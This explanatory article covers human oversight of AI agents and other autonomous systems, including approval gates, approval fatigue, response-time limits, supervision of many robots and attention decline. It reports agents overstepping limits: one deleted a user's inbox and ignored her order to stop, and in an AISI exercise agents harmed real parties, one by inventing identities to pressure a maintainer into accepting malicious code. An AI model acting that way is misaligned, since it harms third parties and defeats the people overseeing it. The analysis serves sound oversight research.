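# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight, and when autonomous systems need continued feedback from people

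## Where people stand in relation to an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, picks an action and carries it out without a person directing every step. Self-driving cars, air-defence guns and AI agents (programs, usually built on language models, that work through multi-step tasks) all fit this description to some degree. The usual terms for how people oversee such systems come from the engineering concept of a control loop. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person has decided on or approved the action. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by default while the person watches and can stop or change what it does. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can affect the action in time.

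The loop here is the operating loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a deployed system repeats as it works. A car with driving automation repeats this cycle many times a second. Its sensors register the road, its software chooses a manoeuvre, the motor and brakes carry it out, and the sensors then register how the car's movement has changed the scene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car of this kind that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car reroutes around traffic by itself, but the driver may override the new route, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver is out of the loop for that function.

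A car can therefore have a human in the loop for some decisions and not for others, so one has to ask about a particular decision.

### Levels of automation and the loop vocabulary

Engineers studied these arrangements as "supervisory control" well before the debate over humans in or on the loop. They compared the person overseeing the system to a manager, who gives staff general instructions and gets summaries back. In the strict sense of the term, a computer runs the fast control loop through its own sensors and motors, while a person plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, steps in when necessary and learns from the result.

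Undersea work drove much of the idea's early development. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, fully autonomous robots did not exist, and remote operators had to cope with time delays and murky pictures. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles from a distance, and how the work changes with the degree of automation. At their MIT laboratory, an operator could program a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and tugged. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated. The operator could interrupt at any moment by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick, so this was effectively on-the-loop supervision.

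Sheridan and Verplank are best known for a scale of ten levels of automation. As PetroWiki, an encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, summarises it, the scale runs from complete human control to complete computer control, and its main lesson was that automation comes in degrees. At level 1 of a revised version, the person does the whole task apart from the machine's physical operation, and at level 2 the person asks the computer to suggest options. In the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", whereas level 6 gives the person "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the operator has dozed off, the computer therefore takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

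The phrase "on the loop" appears in a 2009 US Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft. The loop was a fighter's decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act), which the planners expected computers to compress to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. Because nobody can approve steps at that speed, people would move from being in the loop to being on it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). The planners still wanted people to be able to override an aircraft or change its level of autonomy during a mission.

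Human Rights Watch, writing with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three categories. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. Human Rights Watch still counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. For example, the operator of an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells has half a second to override it, according to the robotic-warfare specialist Peter W. Singer, and few operators are willing to challenge its decisions. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so it had a motive to define the category broadly. Still, its rule seems right for cars and software as much as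 for guns, because the power to override a system is useless if nobody can use it in time.

### A gate or a switch

The ten levels rank systems by how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux argue that this ranking hides a difference in kind that falls between levels 5 and 6. They define being in the loop and being on the loop by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of it can produce an effective output without the person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run produces an output without them, but in some possible run they step in and prevent, modify or override it. The person in the loop has a constitutive role, which Baum and Laux call a gate, and the person on the loop has a corrective role, which they call a switch.

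This gives a usable test, which is to remove the person and see whether any output still takes effect. It also settles some cases that the spatial metaphor leaves unclear. If an output needs a supervisor's sign-off to take effect, the supervisor is a gate, even if signing off has become routine. If it needs no sign-off, a supervisor who watched and did nothing had no causal effect on that output, though they would have intervened if it had been defective. A clerk who reviews a batch of decisions at the end of the day, before any go out, can still change every one of them despite the delay. For Baum and Laux, elapsed time matters less than whether the intervention can come before the output takes effect.

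In one classification, "on the loop" covers more than most people would include. It takes in synchronous oversight, where a person monitors in real time; asynchronous oversight, where a person reads the logs every week and then adjusts the settings or has the system retrained; and anticipatory oversight, where a person fixes limits in advance, such as a driver who sets how sensitive the emergency brake should be. The grouping is logical because all three people stand outside the default chain and can correct it. But someone who reads the log on Friday can't change what the system did on Tuesday. It is clearer to reserve "on the loop" for a person who can still change the act itself, and to treat the reader of logs as out of the loop for past acts but able to influence later ones.

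Being in or on the loop does not guarantee that a person provides effective oversight. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything, for example, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone with the preparation and means to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

Baum and Laux also distinguish cases by where the person's judgement comes from. A radiologist who examines a mammogram alongside an AI system's markings could have reached the same opinion without them, and Baum and Laux call this complementary intelligence. They use the term hybrid intelligence for cases such as a surgeon working through an augmented-reality display that merges scans and AI-generated tissue labels into the field of view, because the surgeon could not have formed the same judgement any other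 way. The distinction is one of degree, and it is independent of the difference between gate and switch. An intensive-care clinician who can overrule an early-warning system may, after long use, have absorbed its way of assessing risk and lost some of the independence that made the power to overrule it valuable.

### Looser uses of "human in the loop"

Many writers use "human in the loop" for almost any human involvement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it to cover people who give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data. They trace this broad usage to three ideas of the human's role that have merged. The operator who must prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, the person who authorises consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and the person whose interactions serve as training material comes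 from machine learning. Someone who uses an AI agent today may fill all three roles.

In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" can mean nearly the opposite of what engineers mean by it. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) apply it to systems in which the AI makes the decisions and people guide it, often as "oracles" who label examples for which the model's predictions are uncertain. They contrast this with a physician who is about to prescribe oral steroids to a diabetic patient when a program suggests reconsidering. They call this arrangement AI-in-the-loop because the physician makes the decision. On the causal definition, the physician is in the loop and the labeller is not, because the labeller's work ended before the decision arose.

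Natarajan and colleagues have a good reason for their distinction, because accuracy scores may suit a system that decides by itself but are a poor measure of one that is supposed to help a doctor. However, the distinction makes the term "human in the loop" ambiguous. A company that says it keeps a human in the loop might mean an employee who approves every payment, or a contractor who labelled some receipts last year.

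### The operating loop and the learning loop

The contractor matters in the learning loop, which runs alongside the operating loop. In the learning loop, people (or other programs) judge a system's behaviour, and a training process changes the system accordingly. The two loops are easy to confuse because one click can serve both.

In the example of the car, it proposes a lane change near the same slip road every morning, and the driver refuses. Each refusal stops that manoeuvre but does not change the software, so the proposal returns the next day. The proposals will stop only if the manufacturer collects such refusals and uses them in training, or rewrites the software by hand.

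In practice, a person can be in one loop without being in the other. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant chatted with the course's 159 participating students about their exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote structured feedback on the assistant's answers. The students had already read those answers, so the tutors could not stop any of them. The tutors' feedback went into a single update instead of being added continuously, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before exposing students to the changes it might cause.

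That caution was reasonable, but it left the tutors doubtful that their work had any effect, and redesigning their interface did not remove the doubt. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing connection between an overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour. Eight tutors on one course are weak evidence of how overseers feel in general, but the case illustrates the structure well, since people reviewed diligently outside the operating loop while the learning loop was rarely closed.

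Mitchell and colleagues warn that training agents on feedback from users whose oversight has deteriorated can reinforce the deterioration.

The terms used to describe the learning loop come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its behaviour. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, by which the system picks its next action. In standard notation, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. The *reward* is a number that scores what the system has just done. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over time, E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], often with later rewards weighted less. Actions that tend to lead to high totals become more probable, and others become less so.

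In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. Considerate driving and helpful tutoring have no built-in score, so in reinforcement from people, developers use human praise, criticism, comparisons or corrections to change the policy. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and training may need an enormous number of scores, so developers often train a second network, the *reward model*, on a limited number of human judgements. It then scores behaviour in place of a person.

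A reward model is a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. If the car's manufacturer trains a reward model only on drivers' refusals, the policy loses points for each proposal a driver would probably reject, so a car that never proposes a lane change has a perfect record. It will stay behind a slow lorry for the length of a motorway, and do the same the next day. This is *persistent pathological behaviour*, meaning harmful or pointless behaviour that a system keeps repeating because its own signals don't penalise it. The driver would notice within minutes, but whether that helps depends on whether the driver can overtake by hand, which is a matter for the operating loop, and whether the complaint reaches the training process.

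A policy can lose human feedback in two ways. If its training stops, it keeps the behaviour it had at that point, good and bad, even if the roads around it change. If it goes on training against a *frozen reward model*, which receives no new human judgements, its behaviour keeps changing in whatever direction raises its scores. Evidence about one situation does not necessarily apply to the other.

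Two questions follow, one about each loop. What can a person in or on the operating loop catch, and what do they miss? Does a system that no longer receives human feedback settle into harmful or pointless behaviour that it does not correct by itself?

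## Approving each action before it happens

An approval gate puts a person in the loop for each action. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked the developer for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A gate can stop a mistake before it does any damage, but only if the mistaken action requires approval, the request shows the mistake, and the person notices it.

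### From proposal to action

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads a supplier's bill, prepares a payment and stops for approval. In the system Cheng and Cheng (2026) describe in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, the agent then sends a structured request with the state of the task, the proposed action, its confidence and any limits that apply. A separate component works out who has the authority to decide, contacts that person through a suitable channel (a text message if the matter is urgent, email if it can wait) and returns the answer to the agent, which then resumes. Cheng and Cheng keep this component outside the agent's program, mainly so that an organisation can apply one set of approval rules to all its agents.

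The separation also matters for safety, because a system may fail to halt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. The agent could ignore her instruction because it was only text. A gate is software that blocks an action until it is approved, whatever the agent does.

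That software has to recognise which actions need approval. Yan built a program in which a language model reads the description of each tool an agent can use and labels its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that fell under the ban, even though nobody had tried to fool it with misleading descriptions. Relying on the agent to flag its own dangerous actions looks riskier still, because a model that can identify a harm when asked about it may still not pause for it in the middle of a task. *SEAM* (2026) compared what models did on harmful computer tasks with what they answered when shown the same view and asked whether to stop or proceed. One model answered "stop" in 277 cases, but as the agent it confirmed the harmful item in 189 of them. Another, set to reason at length, did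 so in 69 of 433.

Approval also depends on the evidence the approver sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. The requests showed commands, but users needed to know what the commands would do to their files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The invoice agent could fail in the same way if its request gave the supplier's name and the amount but left out that the supplier's bank details had changed the week before.

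The request must also reach somebody who can judge it in time. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give the example of the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, which involved no AI. The cathedral's detection system alerted the monitoring office to a fire but did not give its exact location. To avoid false callouts, French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to confirm the fire first. The employee on duty was on his third day and working unsupervised. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade. Requiring approval makes inaction the default, which is good for a payment but dangerous in a fire.

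Even after a person decides on an action, what happens may not match the decision. If the agent edits setup.py between the request and the run, the program that runs is not the one the developer approved. Chiodo and colleagues also raise the possibility of a system that asks a person a genuine question and then ignores the answer.

### How much say the approver has

A person who can only say yes or no has less influence than one who can choose between options or redirect the work. Chiodo and colleagues formalize this difference using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue once it receives an answer. In their scheme, the person is the oracle. A question counts as a real query only if different answers can lead the program to different outputs, and the power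 to halt the program without any output does not count.

The scheme has three classes:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries. Its output is fixed by its input (mathematically, it computes a total function by itself), and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction.
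- In *involved interaction*, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance, and goes on computing with the answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

A route planner can work in any of these ways. It may offer one route for the driver to accept or reject, or list the fastest route and the most economical one for the driver to choose from. Or the driver may type "I want to visit my sibling", answer questions about dates and luggage, and get a recommendation to take the train.

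Under this scheme, a plain approve-or-refuse gate is trivial monitoring, a class that Chiodo and colleagues associate with on-the-loop supervision. By Baum and Laux's causal test, the approver is in the loop, because the action has to wait for that person. The classifications differ because Chiodo and colleagues consider whether the person can shape the action. Every payment needs the invoice clerk's approval, but the clerk has no say in which payments the agent proposes.

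Each class has its typical failures. In trivial monitoring, Chiodo and colleagues expect the passive role to make people tired, too trusting of the machine, or afraid to halt a process that everyone else assumes is fine. In endpoint action, the outcome depends on a single decision, so an unclear display or too little time can cause a mistake that no later check will correct. Chiodo and colleagues place the security gates at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in this class. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the stadium past an AI scanner and the staff who searched the people it flagged. Early accounts pointed to possible human error, but Chiodo and colleagues note that the scanner may have flagged so many harmless visitors that the staff grew tired and stopped trusting it.

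They see the greatest potential for safety in involved interaction, because the person sees intermediate steps and can correct the work before it is finished. They argue this from the structure of the interaction and do not test it on people. They also warn that roles can become unclear, biases can build up over many decisions, and a long series of small exchanges can look like control while changing very little. It also becomes harder to establish afterwards who was responsible for the result. Twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (over a million) options, but a person, unlike an abstract oracle, can manage only the questions.

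### What an approver can catch

Approval works best when a single action would do irreversible harm and the approval request makes that harm plain. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of code. The agent issues a command to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A developer asked to approve that command would have all the information needed to refuse it.

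A more dramatic case came in July 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious run, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, which blocked the code because outside contributions to the project took effect only with a maintainer's approval. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

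The approval step belonged to the open-source project, though. AISI required no approval for its agents' actions on the internet, so they messaged strangers without anyone signing off. AISI learned of the affair when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. It writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One maintainer's refusal also doesn't show how often others would refuse. It probably helped that the code came from strangers, since people have less reason to suspect the work of their own assistant.

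### What approval misses

Some harm is spread over several steps that each look harmless. An agent might copy a customer list into a project folder on Monday and share the folder with a contractor on Thursday. An approver who sees these requests one at a time has little chance of noticing that together they disclose the list. The automated checker that Anthropic built for Claude Code has rules for the simplest cases. If the agent writes code to a file and then runs the file, a person who sees only the second request sees just a file name, but the checker is supposed to judge the code. It also treats a chain of joined commands as one action.

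Approving the whole plan at the start may help with this, since people seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Some of the difference may be because plans need changing more often. But as Zhu and Cai point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), approving a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out.

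*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a series of user studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser, and they must approve irreversible actions. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. One task, adding a particular pizza to an online basket, went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. Another was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent's plan was sensible, but ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct figure.

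Some errors in the same task never appeared on the display. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent happened to ask and one because they were watching the screen at the right moment. An approver can check a stated fact against a source, but has nothing to check when the agent leaves an assumption unstated or never opens a relevant page. As one participant in a later study said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

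More explanation does not necessarily help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people finished tasks with summaries in different formats and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

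For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and tested it on twelve new people. They took about 230 seconds on average to find errors, compared with 271 with the old interface. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which is too little to mean much in so small a group. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. They were judging completed work, but someone approving actions in advance faces the same problem of reading an agent's account of itself. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with defects planted in an agent's programming work, distinguishes perceived oversight (how thorough and confident people feel) from effective oversight (whether they find and deal with the defect). In these terms, the new interface improved perceived oversight much more clearly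 than effective oversight.

### How closely people look

Even when a request shows the harm, the approver may let it pass. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Another is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. Automation bias can affect even the first request, whereas fatigue builds up over time, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

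Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier account. These approval rates alone don't show how many of the harmful requests people refuse, which is the measure that matters. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them.

To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused just six that the checker allowed. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5%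 of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people probably take more care when they have something to lose. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. A more realistic setting seems very unlikely to raise the 14% to 90%.

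The decline over a session is the clearest evidence here for approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Automation bias or requests that testers did not understand could account for much of the rest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on permission prompts that fits both explanations. That research found that displaying a request does not ensure that users understand it, and that users pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated.

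In Yan's experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Although every request described the action in plain language, the 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Only 21% of them let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but 88% let it telephone the airport to confirm the flight.

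Those two figures also show why the 40% overstates the failure. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but many people would be glad of it, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance. Reading private messages is harder to excuse, and 35% approved that.

Adding a person does not always help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A reviewer who overrules a good system or approves the actions of a bad one can do more harm than good.

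### Asking less often

If reviewers' attention is scarce, it seems sensible to reserve it for the actions that matter most. For example, if a team's agents produce 200 requests a day and two are harmful, an alert reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests misses an average of one every five days. A reviewer dulled by habit who catches 30% misses an average of seven in the same period.

Suppose a filter sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest requests, and that these include, on average, 1.6 of the day's two harmful ones. An attentive reviewer misses 0.16 of those, and the other 0.4 run without review, so 0.56 harmful actions get through each day. With these invented figures, selective approval lets through far fewer harmful actions than a tired reviewer checking every request, but more than an alert reviewer checking every request.

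Let *h* be the share of harmful actions that the filter sends to the reviewer, *a* the reviewer's catch rate on those actions, and *b* the catch rate of someone who reviews everything. Selective approval lets fewer harmful actions through than full review if *h* × *a* > *b*. In the example *h* is 0.8, so selective approval does better than the dulled reviewer if *a* exceeds 37.5%. It cannot do better than the alert reviewer, because *a* would have to exceed 112.5%.

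The evidence from Anthropic's testers, in the last two rows of this table, is less encouraging than the optimistic assumption that fewer requests will restore attention to 90%.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests the reviewer sees per day | Catch rate | Harmful actions that run per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 200, alert | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Review all 200, dulled by habit | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Review the riskiest 20, alert | 1.6 | 90% | 0.56 |
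| Review all 200, at the testers' late-session rate | 2 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Review the riskiest 20, at the testers' early-session rate | 1.6 | 17% | 1.73 |

At the testers' rates, selecting which actions people review helps, but hardly enough to matter. Yan's experiment also gives little reason to expect people to pay more attention when they have fewer decisions to make. In one group of 44 participants, a model passed eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in this group blocked 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it isn't an improvement. However, the sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, so there was little fatigue to relieve, and someone who faces 200 requests a day has more to gain.

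A third group of 35 wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 67% of the overreaching requests that were referred back to them. Overall, the group's rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided case by case. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's design cannot confirm this. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements.

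How good the filter needs to be depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer would catch 90% of the harmful actions in a filtered selection but only 30% when reviewing every action, the filter has to pass on more than a third of the harmful actions to improve on reviewing everything. Current filters can probably do that. The first stage of Anthropic's checker flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. At those rates, the filter would send the reviewer about 19 of the 200 requests, including an average of 1.87 of the two harmful ones. If the reviewer caught 90% of those, 0.32 harmful actions a day would get through, including the ones the filter missed. This estimate somewhat overstates the filter's performance, since Anthropic tuned it on the same small set of cases.

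Anthropic sends those flagged actions to a second stage, in which the model reasons at more length, rather than straight to a person. This reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of missed actions to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly classed the action as dangerous but had wrongly treated something the user said as permission for it. This is a good argument for putting such cases to the user, who knows what they meant. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and concedes that its checker is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

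Risk also depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone can reverse it. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the project without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit level of oversight to each type of action, such as transferring money, deleting data, handling passwords or messaging outsiders, and requiring confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. Sorting actions this way should let the team undo most of the 0.4 harmful actions a day that escape review in the example. It does not help against harm that results from a combination of low-risk steps, which now run without anyone seeing them.

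Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation might safely automate them. This is reasonable if the approvals reflect judgement, but reviewers who click "approve" by reflex leave the same record, so the least careful reviewers can appear to provide the strongest case for removing the approval step. Zhu and Cai recommend measuring whether people detect errors rather than whether the system has an approval button. A firm can do this, as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a dangerous request that has no effect even if approved, and counting how often its reviewers refuse it.

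Many users turn off some or all approval requests rather than wait for a carefully designed filter. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports of trouble, and attributes this to the hundreds of requests users would otherwise face per session. New users of Claude Code let about 20% of their sessions run with every action approved automatically, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, so they are relying on their ability to stop the agent instead of approving each action beforehand.

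## Watching a running system with the power to stop it

A supervisor on the loop can stop a mistake only after it has started. To do so, the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide whether to step in, and intervene in a way that stops the system or changes its course.

### The time condition

The system goes on acting while the supervisor works through these steps. Supervision on the loop can therefore prevent a harm only if

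time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to intervene < time to irreversible harm,

with both sides counted from the first sign that a supervisor could have seen.

Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and starts moving a company's shared files to the recycle bin, which it will empty when it finishes. Its supervisor checks the activity log every ten minutes, then needs three minutes to work out what the agent is doing, one to decide what to do and one to cut off its access. Stopping the agent therefore takes up to 15 minutes. If moving the files takes 40 minutes, the supervisor can stop the agent before it empties the bin, and the company can restore everything. If it takes only four, the supervisor will be too late even if they are reading the log when the agent starts, because they still need five minutes to stop it.

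These times vary from one occasion to the next, so many responses can come too late even when the average is fast enough. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. The mean time was about 2.7 seconds, but the results ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. A designer who allows three seconds based on that mean gives many drivers too little time, probably the least attentive ones.

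A supervisor can shorten the total time by stopping the system first and investigating afterwards. Stopping an invoice agent loses a few minutes' work. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, so its driver has to understand more before acting.

### How many systems one person can watch

A person who supervises several systems will usually notice trouble later, because they are often looking at a different one. Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can control effectively, and estimate it with a simple formula:

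FO = NT / IT + 1

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring the robot back up to standard. The fan-out, or the number of robots one person can operate, is NT/IT + 1. If each robot can run alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10, because the operator can attend to nine other robots before the first needs help again.

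Researchers disagree about whether the fan-out estimate is an upper limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes it as a predicted upper bound for identical vehicles that work independently. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, mathematically and in simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the estimate, and that its size depends on variation in the two times and on the order in which the operator serves the robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report a model more accurate than earlier ones. The formula is best treated as a rough guide.

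The fan-out metric probably overestimates how many robots one person can supervise. As Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, it ignores false alarms. If each robot in the example also raises one false alarm per ten-minute cycle, and dismissing it takes a minute, each robot takes two minutes of the operator's time per cycle instead of one, so the operator can manage five robots.

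A bigger problem is that neglect time measures how long it takes for a robot's work to get worse, which may be long after the robot becomes dangerous. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead relate fan-out to activity time, which is how long a robot works effectively before it needs a new command. They observe that people may not want to neglect a robot even when it can act alone. If a supervisor checks ten systems in turn for one minute each, every system runs unwatched for nine minutes at a time. Suppose a fault begins just after the supervisor moves on and can do irreversible damage in five minutes. The supervisor has to return and finish the next check in less than five minutes, so one person can watch at most four systems.

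Even four may be too many if the systems fail together. The formula assumes that robots need help at different times, but ten agents running the same model may all misread the same confusing web page within a minute of each other. Their supervisor would need a single control that stops all of them.

### How attention and skill decline

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more contacts as their watches went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the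 *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth also found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

The supervisor of a reliable agent may wait weeks for a real fault, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Rest breaks won't fix this part of the problem, because the faults will still be rare.

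In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think human operators are unreliable, but leave the operators whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is often the hardest part. Designers also expect operators to check the decisions of a machine that was installed because it decides better or faster than people do. With little practice, operators lose the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

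The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is the slow or clumsy response of people who have to take over from failed automation. It can appear within one session, because a person who hasn't been steering has a poorer grasp of the situation. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system that later failed. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions. They had registered the information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews that suggest the same happens with programming agents. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests, and they found it hard to fix even simple problems in code they had not written.

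Skill loss takes longer and is harder to measure. The best recent evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and a fall of about a fifth within months is large.

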